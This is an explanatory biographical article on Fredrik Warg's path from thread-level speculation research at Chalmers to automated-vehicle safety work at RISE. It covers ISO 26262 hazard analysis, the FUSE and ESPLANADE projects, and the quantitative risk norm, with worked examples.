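# Fredrik Warg: from computer engineering at Chalmers to automated-driving safety at RISE

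## Who is Fredrik Warg, and what is automotive functional safety?

Fredrik Warg is a senior researcher and research lead at RISE, Sweden's state-owned research institute, where he works on how to show that automated vehicles are safe. He trained as an electrical and computer engineer and took his doctorate in processor design before he began working on vehicles. Much of his later work is about what argument and evidence should be enough for carmakers to let a vehicle drive itself on a public road.

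### His post and career

Warg works in the Dependable Transport Systems unit of RISE's Safety and Transport division. The unit studies the functional safety and information security of programmable electronics, mainly in vehicles, according to RISE's profile of his colleague *Anders Thorsén*. Much of that research involves testing active safety functions, which try to prevent crashes. *Fredrik Warg*, his own RISE profile, lists his interests as safety and cybersecurity assurance for connected automated systems, safe AI, and software development for dependable systems. He has taken part in over 15 national and European research projects and has led two national ones, both on the safety of automated vehicles.

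He also carries out functional safety assessments, in which an assessor examines how a company developed a product and judges whether it is safe enough by the standard. He helps write the standards too, and an earlier version of RISE's *Fredrik Warg* lists four such efforts. ISO 26262 is the main one and covers malfunctions in vehicle electronics. ISO 21448 covers functions that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken. ISO/TS 5083, published in April 2025, is guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of automated driving, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025). ISO has already marked it for revision. OpenODD is a software-readable format for describing a vehicle's operating conditions. Large international committees produce documents like these, so Warg is one expert among many.

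His career in outline:

- **1999:** master's degree in electrical engineering from Luleå University of Technology.
- **2006:** doctorate in computer engineering from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, on running parts of a sequential program in parallel.
- **2013–2016:** the FUSE project, on functional safety and vehicle architectures for automated driving.
- **2017–2020:** the ESPLANADE project, on how to argue that an automated vehicle is safe.
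- **After ESPLANADE:** SALIENCE4CAV, a three-year project on keeping vehicles safe while their software changes.

The dates of FUSE and ESPLANADE come from Warg's slides, *ESPLANADE* (2020). Semcon's *New research project for safer autonomous vehicles* names him as project manager of the third project, and RISE's *SALIENCE4CAV* gives the project's budget as SEK 18 million.

### The institute, the money and the research centre

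Warg came to RISE through SP Technical Research Institute of Sweden, a testing and research institute based in Borås, the town near Gothenburg where he has his office. Sweden once had more than 30 small industrial research institutes, most of them run as foundations. RISE's *Organisation* describes how the state brought them together. In 1997 it set up a holding company for its shares in the institutes, and from 2002 the institutes gathered into four groups, one of which became SP. In 2009 the holding company took the name RISE and bought all the shares in SP. SP kept its own name until the end of 2016, when it merged with two sister institutes, as IPW reported in *RISE institutes SP, Swedish ICT and Innventia will merge* (2016). SP was the legal entity that became RISE, by changing its name, according to EMPIR's *The RISE institutes Innventia, SP, and Swedish ICT have merged*. "SP" on Warg's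 older papers and "RISE" on the newer ones therefore refer to the same employer.

The money for his three main vehicle projects came through FFI, a research programme that the Swedish state and the vehicle industry fund together. The state partners are Vinnova (the innovation agency), the Swedish Transport Administration and the Swedish Energy Agency. The industry partners are Scania, AB Volvo, Volvo Cars and the suppliers' association FKG. In *This is FFI*, Vinnova puts the programme at about SEK 1 billion a year, half of it from the state, but in a more recent call it gives the state's share as SEK 420 million.

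Under Vinnova's spring 2026 call, *Transport and Mobility Solutions*, business must cover at least 25 percent of each project's costs, and Vinnova aims to pay no more than half the costs of the whole programme. A university or institute that sells nothing on a market can recover all its costs, while a large company doing industrial research normally recovers half. If an institute spends SEK 4 million on a project and a large carmaker spends SEK 6 million, Vinnova could pay all of the institute's costs and half of the carmaker's, or SEK 7 million in total. The carmaker would pay the remaining SEK 3 million, which is 30 percent of the project and meets the 25 percent minimum. But because Vinnova would be paying 70 percent, other projects would have to receive a smaller share to keep the programme at half.

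The companies that pay for part of this research want methods they can use, and their engineers do some of the work, so the methods are exposed early to real engineering problems. But this also means that some of the people proposing how to judge automated vehicles work for the firms that want to sell them. Warg's co-authors on a central paper from ESPLANADE, for example, came from RISE, Volvo Technology, and two developers of automated driving, Zenuity and Autonomous Intelligent Driving.

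Many of these people also meet at SAFER, a vehicle and traffic safety centre at Lindholmen Science Park in Gothenburg. Chalmers hosts the centre and, in *Traffic safety research at Safer*, counts close to 50 partners from the car industry, universities and public authorities. SAFER gives partners a shared workplace and access to test tracks, driving simulators and databases of ordinary driving, and it pays for small preliminary studies. It reports more than 400 completed projects since its start in 2006. RISE has a seat on the board, and Martin Sanfridson, who wrote with Warg while at Volvo, now represents RISE on SAFER's research council.

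### The basic concepts

An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task for an extended period. Cruise control is not an ADS, because a person still watches the road and is responsible for what the car does. Engineers sort driving automation into levels, and the guidance in ISO/TS 5083 covers levels 3 and 4. At level 3, the system drives under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At level 4, the vehicle can do all the driving itself, also under certain conditions.

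Functional safety is the discipline of showing that malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems do not create unacceptable risk. It covers faults such as a sensor reporting the wrong wheel speed, but not a bald tyre. It also excludes harm caused by a function that works exactly as designed, which ISO 21448 covers. For example, an automatic emergency brake may correctly stop the car for a pedestrian, but someone may get hurt because a heavy truck is following close behind.

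ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. It applies to all series-production vehicles except mopeds. The current edition dates from 2018. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* covers the concept phase, the early stage of development when engineers decide what "safe" has to mean for a new function. A third edition is in preparation, and the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* went out for a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026. The standard aims to remove unreasonable risk, which it ties to "valid societal moral concepts", though some risk always remains.

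The concept phase centres on hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers first list the hazards, which are malfunctions described at the level of the whole vehicle, such as "the car slows down less than the driver asks". They then pair each hazard with the situations in which it might strike. A hazard combined with a situation makes a hazardous event, and each event gets three ratings:

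- **Severity**, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death).
- **Exposure**, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), for how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation.
- **Controllability**, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable), for the chance that the driver or someone else can still avoid the harm.

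For each hazard that needs further risk reduction, the engineers write a safety goal, a top-level safety requirement on the whole vehicle function. The three ratings determine the goal's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a grade from A to D for how rigorously the developers must meet it, with D the strictest. The grade below A is QM, for "quality management", which means ordinary good development practice is enough.

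Every later step depends on the list of safety goals being complete. If the engineers miss a goal, they can meet all the others perfectly and still deliver a dangerous car. ISO 26262 therefore requires them to argue in writing that the list is complete, and requires that argument to be reviewed with the highest degree of independence in the standard. The argument becomes part of the safety case, which sets out the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe enough.

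The last concept, the operational design domain (ODD), matters mostly for automated vehicles. It is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which an ADS is designed to operate. A robotaxi that serves a whole city in winter has a much larger ODD than a system designed only for dry motorways by day. The safety case has to hold everywhere inside the ODD, so a developer who cannot yet prove that the system is safe in snow can exclude snow from the ODD.

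### A worked example: weak brakes

In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) show how a HARA works for a human-driven car, using a simple fault inside the vehicle that limits its braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. They do not rate the fault, so the ratings here come from *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, in which Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) assessed nine hazards and 201 driving situations for the US road-safety agency. The ratings are only an illustration, because that study covers hydraulic brakes and the car in the Swedish example has electronically controlled brakes.

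Take a car at 90 km/h, which is 25 m/s, and a pedestrian who steps into the road. Suppose that sound brakes would give 8 m/s². The stopping distance, leaving out the driver's reaction time, is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

- with sound brakes, 25² / (2 × 8) ≈ 39 metres;
- with the fault, 25² / (2 × 4) ≈ 78 metres.

Where the car without the fault would have stopped, the faulty one is still travelling at about 64 km/h. A pedestrian hit at that speed may well die, so severity is S3. The driver already has the brake pedal to the floor and can do little else, so controllability is C3.

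Exposure is more difficult to rate. It should reflect how often a driver needs to brake much harder than 4 m/s². Becker and colleagues gave E4 to hard braking at medium speed in heavy traffic, reasoning that it could plausibly take up more than a tenth of driving time. That rating seems high if one counts only the moments when 4 m/s² would not be enough, but it is the cautious choice. For severity S3, the standard's lookup table, which Becker and colleagues reprint, gives ASIL D only when exposure and controllability are both in their highest class. Each step down in either one lowers the grade by one letter, and the grade below A is QM.

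The weak brakes, at S3, E4 and C3, therefore get ASIL D. For classes 1 and up, adding the three class numbers gives the same results as the full table. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM.

A hazard takes the worst grade it receives in any situation, and Becker and colleagues rated insufficient deceleration ASIL D. They combined it with total loss of braking in one safety goal: "Prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking under all vehicle operating conditions." A manufacturer could add numbers to this goal, such as a minimum braking capacity and the longest time allowed between the fault and the danger. The American team used this goal and seven others to derive 198 detailed requirements for the brake system and its parts.

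The final letter is less objective than it looks. Becker and colleagues rated evasive manoeuvres with heavy braking at high speed as uncommon, which is only E2. Using E2 in the pedestrian example would lower the result from D to B, even though the car, the fault and the person in the road are the same. For another hazard, unintended acceleration, two of their analysts disagreed about whether a situation was C2 or C3, and they did not resolve it. For a human-driven car, engineers can at least look up how people drive and how often they brake hard, and the brakes being analysed do not change those habits.

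### What changes when the car decides

An ADS changes that arrangement because it chooses which situations it enters. If it has the same fault and detects that its brakes can now manage only 4 m/s², it can slow from 90 to 64 km/h and again be able to stop within 39 metres. It can also leave a longer gap to the car in front. A fault rated ASIL D with a human driver may then require only more cautious driving, provided that the system detects the fault reliably and reacts in time.

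Comfort settings have a similar effect. Warg and colleagues imagine an ADS that is told braking harder than 3 m/s² is unpleasant for passengers. If it plans its driving around that limit, it will very rarely need to brake harder than 4 m/s². The instruction is meant for comfort, but it also changes the exposure rating and therefore the ASIL.

The reasoning risks becoming circular. Engineers rate exposure to decide how dependable the system must be, but exposure now depends on how the system behaves, which they have yet to design. Controllability is also a problem, since passengers who are not driving can do little to prevent an accident. The list of situations, which ran to 201 for one brake system, becomes practically endless when the function under analysis is "drive safely from A to B" rather than "brake when the driver presses the pedal".

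## How did he get from processor research at Chalmers to vehicle safety at SP?

Per Stenström, a professor of computer architecture, supervised Warg at Chalmers. The two wrote four conference papers and a journal article, all about thread-level speculation (TLS). Warg then worked for Stenström's start-up. By late 2014 he was at SP, writing about the safety of software components.

### Why extra cores do not help a single program

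While Warg was writing his thesis, chipmakers were replacing single processors with chips that carried several, known as cores. Two cores can run two programs at once, but an ordinary program is a single sequence of instructions, any of which may need the result of an earlier one. It runs on one core while the others sit idle. Programmers can split the work by hand, but this is slow and easy to get wrong. Warg (2006), in *Techniques to Reduce Thread-Level Speculation Overhead*, looked for ways to split existing programs automatically while they run, without translating their source code again.

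TLS runs parts of a sequential program in parallel on a guess that they do not depend on each other. When the guess is wrong, the hardware discards the affected work and redoes it. The program always produces the same answer as if it had run in sequence, so a wrong guess wastes only time and energy.

Warg mostly split programs at function calls. A program that calls a function normally waits for it to finish and then goes on with the code after the call, the continuation. Warg and Stenström, in *Limits on Speculative Module-level Parallelism in Imperative and Object-oriented Programs*, describe how the two can overlap:

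1. The original thread (a sequence of instructions that a core works through) enters the function. A second, speculative thread starts on the continuation.
2. The speculative thread keeps everything it writes in its core's cache, a small fast memory, and leaves main memory untouched.
3. The hardware monitors what both threads read and write. If the function has already computed a value that the continuation needs, the hardware passes it on.
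4. If the continuation reads a value and the function changes that value afterwards, the continuation has worked with old data. The hardware discards the faulty work, along with any threads that grew out of it, and starts again.
5. If nothing goes wrong, the speculative thread commits, which means that its results go to main memory. Threads commit in the program's original order, so one that finishes early has to wait.

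In an invented example, a function and a continuation each need 1,000 cycles, or ticks of the processor's clock. In sequence they take 2,000 cycles. If starting the second thread takes 100 cycles and the guess is right, the continuation finishes at cycle 1,100 and the program runs about 1.8 times as fast.

Suppose that at cycle 950 the function changes a value that the continuation has already read. The hardware discards 850 cycles of work and takes another 100 to restart the thread. The continuation then runs from cycle 1,050 to 2,050, so the program finishes 50 cycles later than it would have without speculation. If the violation happened at cycle 300 instead, the continuation would restart at 400 and finish at 1,400, still well before the 2,000 cycles needed without speculation.

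Short functions can also slow the program down, even when the guess is right. Running a 20-cycle function alongside its continuation saves at most 20 cycles, but starting the thread takes 100, so the program loses at least 80.

### The 2001 limit study

Warg and Stenström first wanted to know how much this kind of speculation could ever gain. They took ten programs, four in C and six in Java, including file compressors, a Go player and a neural network. They recorded the programs' calls, returns and memory accesses in a simulator, then replayed the recordings on four model machines, each less ideal than the one before.

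The first machine had unlimited processors, never mispredicted and started threads without overhead. Even so, the average speedup was only 3.4 for the C programs and 3.6 for the Java programs. The neural network ran 116 times faster, but they used the harmonic mean, which keeps a single outlier from dominating. The averages were low because most functions were short and overlapped little, however many processors were free. They had expected Java to do better, since object-oriented programs should call functions more often and keep their data more separate, but they found no real difference.

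On the second machine, where wrong guesses had consequences, most of the neural network's huge gain disappeared because each pass through its main loop updates data that other passes share. Return values caused less trouble than the researchers had feared, because many functions return nothing or return a value the program never uses. For the rest, they tried a simple predictor that adds the difference between the last two values to the last value. It guessed between 20 and 80 percent of return values correctly in seven of the ten programs.

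The third machine had a limited number of processors. Eight were enough for nearly all the available speedup, and many programs gained little from more than four.

The fourth machine also included the time needed to start, commit and roll back threads. With an overhead of 100 cycles for each, roughly that of an experimental multicore design called Hydra, both file compressors ran slower than without speculation. At 1,000 cycles they ran more than ten times slower. Most of their functions last less than 20 cycles, so they repeated the 20-cycle case above thousands of times. With eight processors and 100-cycle overheads, useful work took up only 40 percent of the processing time for the C programs and 20 percent for the Java programs. The rest went on discarded work and managing threads.

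These figures are for a simplified machine that completed one instruction every cycle and never waited for memory, and the programs ran on small inputs. The study is better evidence for where speculation loses time than for how fast a real chip would be.

### Speculating only when it pays

Much of the later work was about recognising bad guesses in advance. One method, run-length prediction, deals with short functions. In 2003 Warg and Stenström tested the principle by switching speculation off for every function that ran for less than a set time. With an overhead of 200 cycles and a threshold of 500, six of nine programs ran nearly as fast as with no overhead. The two researchers then designed a predictor that estimates a function's running time from earlier calls, and it was right 83 to 99 percent of the time.

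Misspeculation prediction deals with dependences by having the hardware record which calls led to violations and stop speculating on them. In 2005 Warg and Stenström found that starting a thread at every call on an eight-core chip produced, on average, three times as much overhead as useful work. Their predictor cut the overhead by a factor of six. On those averages alone, an hour of useful work would take four hours of processor time without the predictor and one and a half with it. Most programs ran about as fast as before, so the main gains were lower energy use and more cores free for other work.

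In the thesis, Warg also found that failed guesses can be useful. A thread that the hardware later discards may already have fetched data from slow main memory into a cache, where other threads can reach it quickly. For some programs, this early fetching contributed more to the speedup than running code in parallel did. That complicates the case for avoiding every failed guess, because a predictor that prevents one also prevents the early fetch.

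The last study examined where the speculative thread should run. Some cores can run two or more threads at once, a feature called simultaneous multithreading. Threads on the same core compete for its resources, while threads on different cores have to send data across the chip. In *Dual-Thread Speculation*, Warg and Stenstrom (2006) compared the two arrangements in detailed simulations and found that sharing a core performed better, because communication between cores reduced performance more than competition within a core did. They then proposed a much simpler design with only two threads, which gave most of the gain of a system with eight. The paper won a best paper award, according to Stenström (2010), in *Curriculum Vitae of Dr. Per Stenström*.

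Warg had defended his thesis in June of that year. The faculty opponent, who questions the candidate in public at a Swedish thesis defence, was Antonio González of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona. González had worked on the same problem, and Warg and Stenström had cited his research in 2001.

### Nema Labs

According to Stenström, Warg's first job after his doctorate was at Nema Labs. Stenström founded the company in 2007 and ran it until 2009. It sold a tool that helped programmers adapt sequential code to multicore chips, so the work stayed close to Warg's thesis.

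A patent application from January 2008 gives some idea of what he did there. Busck, Engbom and colleagues (2008), in *Speculative Throughput Computing*, with Stenström and Warg as the other two inventors, describe software that tests a program, estimates how well several methods of speculation would work on it, and picks one. For each piece of the program, the estimated time is:

start-up cost + (instructions × cycles per instruction) + cost of speculative reads and writes + (*p* × roll-back cost) + ((1 − *p*) × commit cost)

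Here *p* is the probability of a wrong guess. The whole takes as long as its slowest piece, so the expected speedup is the sequential time divided by that piece's time.

In the earlier example, suppose a roll-back takes 1,000 cycles, a commit takes 50, and the reads and writes take no extra time. If one guess in ten fails, the continuation takes an average of 100 + 1,000 + 100 + 45 = 1,245 cycles, for a speedup of 1.6. If nine in ten fail, it takes 2,005 cycles and speculation is no longer worthwhile. Warg and Stenström had studied predictors that choose whether to speculate as a program runs, whereas the Nema Labs software makes that choice beforehand.

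### The move to SP

The journal version of the dual-thread study came out in 2008. After that, the dblp computer science bibliography lists nothing by Warg until November 2014, when he published as a researcher at SP in Borås. He had joined SP by then, but it is unclear exactly when, or how long he stayed at Nema Labs. His RISE staff profile has no starting date, and neither RISE nor Stenström explains why he changed fields.

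His first safety paper, *Safety ADD* (Warg, Vedder and colleagues, 2014), presented a tool for working with safety contracts. A safety contract specifies what a software component (a reusable piece of a larger program) guarantees about safety, provided that stated assumptions about its surroundings hold. For example, a component that calculates a car's speed might guarantee a result accurate to 1 km/h, assuming it gets a fresh wheel-sensor reading every 10 milliseconds, which another component must then guarantee.

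The component's designer uses the tool to write the contract and ships it with the component. A developer who combines several components links their assumptions and guarantees in a graphical editor, and the tool checks that they match. This check can reveal that a component gets a reading only every 50 milliseconds when it needs one every 10, but somebody still has to test or analyse each component to make sure it meets its own guarantees.

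Warg joined work that others at SP had already begun. In *Safety contract based design of software components*, Soderberg and Johansson (2013) had proposed how a tool could verify safety contracts automatically. SP developed the tool in its part of the nSafeCer project, which ran from April 2012 to March 2015 with SEK 1,785,204 from Vinnova. According to Vinnova's *nSafeCer_SP*, SP adapted the tool to ISO 26262, tried it on a demonstration system for car software, and used the ideas in paid work for customers in 2014 and 2015. Warg also co-wrote two papers, in 2015 and 2016, on how vehicles in a close convoy can relay radio messages reliably.

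### FUSE

Rolf Johansson, the Johansson of the 2013 paper, managed FUSE ("Functional Safety and Evolvable architectures for autonomy"), the first of the three large projects on automated vehicles in Warg's career. SP coordinated the project, which ran from October 2013 to September 2016. SAFER's *FUSE* lists the other partners as Volvo Cars, the Stockholm technical university KTH, and the engineering and consulting firms Semcon, Comentor and Qamcom. Vinnova contributed SEK 6,615,202, about half of the SEK 13 million budget that Semcon announced.

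Volvo had a practical reason to take part, as it had just presented Drive Me, a plan to have self-driving cars on roads in and around Gothenburg by 2017. ISO 26262 was written for cars with a human driver, and nobody knew how much of it would still work without one. In Semcon's announcement, Volvo's Erik Coelingh described the aim as vehicles that "handle every conceivable scenario in traffic on their own". That is hard for safety engineers to check, because they would first need to know what the conceivable scenarios are.

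The partners set out to find the limits of existing systems and standards, suggest changes to ISO 26262, and create a reference architecture (a general plan for how the parts of a self-driving vehicle should fit together). Two work packages covered safety methods and architecture, a third was for testing the results, and a fourth was for sharing them.

In Vinnova's *FUSE*, the project members report that they met their goals. They say they worked out how automated vehicles differ from manually driven ones, produced the architecture, and validated all the results "in realistic examples". Vinnova published their assessment without editing it. Their description of the validation is vaguer than the original plan, since Semcon had announced that the partners would evaluate their solutions in real vehicles.

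Their main conclusion came with a condition. They found that it was feasible to assess the safety of automated road vehicles, provided that researchers went on to investigate six areas:

- the relationship between the driver and the vehicle;
- how to carry out a HARA;
- how to arrange the system's layers of decision-making;
- incomplete redundancy, where a back-up covers only part of what it backs up;
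- refinement, the work of turning top-level safety requirements into detailed ones;
- verification, or checking that the finished system meets them.

Those six areas cover most of the work of making a safety case, so FUSE produced a research agenda more than a method a carmaker could use straight away.

### Letting the hazard analysis define the function

In September 2016, the project's last month, Warg and Johansson proposed an approach to the second of these areas. *Defining Autonomous Functions Using Iterative Hazard Analysis and Requirements Refinement* (Warg, Gassilewski and colleagues, 2016) starts from a weakness in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. Engineers first define a function, which the standard calls an item, and then look for hazards within that definition. The driver is responsible for everything outside it. If a cruise control is not designed to react to a moose, the driver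 has to brake, and the missing reaction does not count as a fault.

An automated vehicle has no driver to cover such gaps. It could meet its whole specification and still hit the moose, because the specification was too narrow. Warg and colleagues therefore reverse the order and make the definition of the function a result of the hazard analysis. The engineers start with a rough definition, look for hazards, widen the definition to deal with what they find, and analyse it again.

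In an invented example, the first definition of a motorway driving system covers staying in lane and keeping a distance from the car ahead. Going through possible situations, the engineers find that the definition does not mention a stationary object in the lane, so they add the ability to detect such objects and stop. In the next round of analysis, they find that traffic may hit the stopped car from behind. They might then add the ability to change lane or pull onto the shoulder, each of which brings its own hazards.

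Two tools support the process. The first is a set of generic trees of situations and hazards, which branch from broad categories into specific cases and help engineers look beyond the original function. The second is a way of classifying hazardous events so that engineers can pick out the "dimensioning" cases, those demanding enough to determine the design. In the motorway example, a system that can stop for a stationary lorry on a wet road can also stop for one on a dry road at the same speed, so the dry case adds no new requirement.

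The method deals well with the narrow specification because it makes engineers question the definition. It helps less with completeness, because a tree makes a missing branch easier to notice but cannot provide the proof the safety case needs that no branch is missing.

Four years later, in 2020, Warg and Johansson, with five new co-authors, gave up on listing situations as the basis for safety goals. Johansson had by then moved to the developer Autonomous Intelligent Driving. They concluded that a complete list is unnecessary and cannot be achieved unless the ODD is very limited. They instead proposed a quantitative risk norm (QRN), which limits how often each class of harm may occur. The older approach might still work for a slow shuttle on a single fenced route, where engineers might be able to list every relevant situation.

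## What did the ESPLANADE project propose for judging whether an automated vehicle is safe enough?

ESPLANADE, which Warg coordinated from January 2017 to March 2020, produced the QRN. The project had 11 partners: RISE, KTH, Volvo Cars, Volvo Technology, the suppliers Aptiv and Veoneer, the automated-driving developer Zenuity, and the specialist firms Comentor, Qamcom, Semcon and Systemite. In the project's final report, Warg names five research areas, largely carried over from FUSE: interaction between people and an ADS, the HARA, decision-making within the system, sensors that only partly back each other up, and refinement of safety requirements.

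The partners wrote 18 papers on these questions. Their two example vehicles, both at level 4, were a truck that drives itself on the motorway between terminals and a car with a motorway pilot.

### Handing over control

A level 4 vehicle may still change hands during a trip. In the truck example, a person drives out of the terminal, hands over to the ADS on the motorway and takes back control before the truck leaves its ODD. If the person does not respond, the ADS brakes to a standstill in its lane. Johansson, Nilsson and Larsson (2017), in *Safe Transitions Between a Driver and an Automated Driving System*, analysed three hazards in such handovers:

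- **Mode confusion:** the person believes that the ADS is driving when it is not, or the reverse.
- **Unfair transition:** the person or the ADS has to take control without being ready and able to drive.
- **Stuck in transition:** the handover drags on for so long that the driving suffers.

Warg, Ursing and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Analysis of Interactions Between Human Users and Automated Driving Systems*, developed a way to look for these hazards in a proposed design. Their paper won a best paper award at ERTS 2020, a congress on embedded systems in Toulouse. The analysis has four steps:

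1. Propose a protocol for the handover, meaning who signals what and in which order.
2. Draw the sequence of signals between the person and the ADS, including the possible delays.
3. For each signal that could go wrong, trace the consequences forward, then trace the causes back to human errors and component failures.
4. Judge the remaining risk, and redesign the interface if the risk is too high.

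In an invented example, the truck driver takes back control by pressing a button. A sleeve could catch the button, or a short circuit could send the same signal. Either would make the ADS stop steering without the driver knowing, which is mode confusion. The designers might require the driver to hold the wheel as well, so that no single slip or fault could hand over control.

The method's strength is that it covers human slips and broken parts in the same analysis, but it lacks practical testing. *Human interaction safety analysis (HISA)*, a later catalogue entry from the European research project VALU3S, rates the method's maturity as low and notes that nobody had applied it to real use cases.

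### Why the standard's hazard analysis does not fit

After a safe handover, the ADS must still drive well. In the QRN paper, Warg and colleagues give four reasons why the HARA in ISO 26262 is a poor tool for deciding what safe driving requires. The weak brakes example has already shown two of them: exposure depends on the ADS's own decisions, and a fault is not necessarily a hazard if the ADS can adapt its driving. A third is that the list of situations is practically endless.

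The remaining reason is that frequencies vary with time and place. Snow depends on the season, and pedestrians run into some streets far more often than others, but a HARA uses one exposure rating for all times and places. This mainly affects performance. A rating strict enough for the street outside a school could make the vehicle needlessly slow everywhere else. An ADS with good local data could instead slow down near the school at eight in the morning and drive past it normally at midnight.

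Warg and colleagues also considered using traffic rules, such as never exceeding the speed limit, as safety goals. They rejected this because it would be hard to show that any set of rules was complete, or that following it would prevent accidents. They had a similar objection to responsibility-sensitive safety, a mathematical model of careful driving under which the vehicle should never cause an accident. The model does not consider how often accidents happen or how severe they are. They thought such rules may help an ADS meet its safety goals, but somebody has to set those goals first.

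### A budget for harm

In the QRN, the developer divides outcomes into consequence classes, such as light injury, moderate injury and death, and gives each class a maximum frequency. There can also be classes for events in which nobody gets hurt, such as a bumper being dented or a pedestrian having to jump aside. These would normally have higher limits.

The developer then assigns each possible incident to exactly one incident type, and each type becomes one safety goal. For example, a goal might set a maximum frequency for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at speeds under 10 km/h.

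To choose the types, the developer has to know how often each one leads to each consequence, and the engineers have to be able to design for the differences between them. Separating collisions at 17 km/h from those at 19 km/h would probably be too fine a distinction, but a boundary at 10 km/h may make sense if severe injuries become much more likely above it. A separate type for pedestrians with haemophilia would be useless, because no sensor can recognise them.

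This approach makes the list of safety goals complete by definition. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) points out that the developer can always add a type for "other" incidents. But the developer still has to show that these incidents are rare enough, which means studying situations and failures. Warg and colleagues accept this, but they move the work to the design stage, where engineers look for ways to meet the goals. An overlooked situation can still make the vehicle dangerous, but it no longer leaves a gap in the definition of "safe".

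For each consequence class *j*, the contributions of all *n* incident types must add up to less than the limit:

*f*(*j*, 1) + *f*(*j*, 2) + … + *f*(*j*, *n*) < limit(*j*)

Here *f*(*j*, *k*) is how often incidents of type *k* lead to consequence *j*.

In an invented example, there are only two incident types. Slow collisions with pedestrians occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 1,000 per billion hours of driving. Of these, 70 percent cause light injuries and 30 percent moderate ones. Faster collisions occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 100 per billion hours, and 40 percent cause light injuries, 40 percent moderate injuries and 20 percent deaths. The limits are 10⁻⁶ per hour for light injuries, 4 × 10⁻⁷ for moderate injuries and 10⁻⁸ for deaths. Per billion hours, this gives:

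| Consequence | From slow collisions | From faster collisions | Total | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light injury | 700 | 40 | 740 | 1,000 |
| Moderate injury | 300 | 40 | 340 | 400 |
| Death | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The vehicle meets both injury limits but causes twice as many deaths as the norm permits. If the developer cuts faster collisions to 40 per billion hours (4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour), the totals fall to 716, 316 and 8, and the vehicle meets all three limits.

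A vehicle that brakes earlier may turn some of its faster collisions into slow ones. If all 60 of the faster collisions removed here became slow ones, slow collisions would rise to 1,060 per billion hours. The totals would be 758, 334 and 8, still within the limits, so the developer could allow more slow collisions in exchange for fewer deaths.

### From the budget to the components

Numerical goals also change how engineers pass requirements down to the parts of the system. Under ISO 26262, a component normally inherits the ASIL of the safety goal it supports. An ASIL A goal could in theory depend on thousands of software elements, each developed to ASIL A and each able to violate the goal. Warg and colleagues say the standard is implicitly based on simpler designs than that. When goals are expressed as frequencies, engineers can add up how much each element contributes to the total failure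 rate. If 1,000 elements each fail dangerously once in a billion hours, and any one failure violates the goal, the goal is violated about once in a million hours.

Backup sensors have the opposite effect. If two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million, so neither sensor has to be outstanding by itself. But fog can affect both at once, which makes the true rate much higher. ESPLANADE did not find a complete method for sensors that only partly back each other up.

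The same budget covers software bugs, hardware faults and sensors with too short a range. ISO divides these problems between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so a developer who follows the two standards separately may miss inconsistencies between them.

### Objections to the risk norm

Warg and colleagues expected the proposal to be controversial because it amounts to saying that a developer is "allowed to kill and injure these many persons per operational hour". They reply that current standards also accept some deaths, only less openly, and that leaving the numbers implicit can hide weaknesses. This is a good reply, since no developer can promise zero accidents on open roads. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) supports it with the legal argument that rules treating safety as absolute leave developers in legal uncertainty and could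 even block the technology. It is less clear how a court would treat a written budget for deaths, and Warg's final report leaves the relationship between acceptable risk and legal consequences to future research.

The total number of deaths can also be acceptable when their distribution is unfair. In the invented example, the vehicle would still pass if all eight deaths per billion hours were children. Warg and colleagues say it would hardly be acceptable to assign all the deaths to collisions with children on the grounds that children are harder to avoid, even if the total were lower than for human drivers. But they give no rule against it. Koopman and Widen likewise warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that the total risk can fall while some of it shifts to other people.

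Warg returned to the choice of criteria in *Choosing Risk Acceptance Criteria for Safe Automated Driving*, a 2024 workshop paper with Fredrik Sandblom and three others. In their safety argument, Gyllenhammar and colleagues cite it for the idea that developers could limit the transfer of harm and the risk in specific situations, as well as the overall risk of harm. For example, developers could set a separate limit for children.

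Extra limits would make the norm even harder to check, and deaths are already too rare for a developer to measure their rate before a vehicle goes on sale. To show with 95 percent confidence that the death rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, a developer would need about 300 million hours of driving without a death. A hundred test vehicles running day and night would take about 340 years. A separate limit of 10⁻⁹ for children would require ten times as many hours.

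Warg and colleagues have only a partial answer. Developers can use accident databases, rather than their own crashes, to learn what share of collisions at a given speed are fatal, but they still have to find out how often their vehicles would crash. The thesis *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* examines ways to estimate this from near-collisions, which are much more common.

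One such method is subset simulation. It repeatedly selects the simulated drives that came closest to a crash and varies them, reaching a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, tested it on a simulated cruise control with emergency braking and a limited view ahead, while other cars cut in front. They obtained injury probabilities comparable to those from ordinary random simulation, using less than a thousandth of the samples. However, the simulation can still leave out an event that nobody thought to model.

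The largest gap is that the method prescribes no figures for the limit. Warg and colleagues call "safe enough" an open question. They expect society and customers to set the highest acceptable frequency, while the state of the art determines the lowest one a developer can credibly claim. A developer can therefore follow the method correctly and still set the limit far too high.

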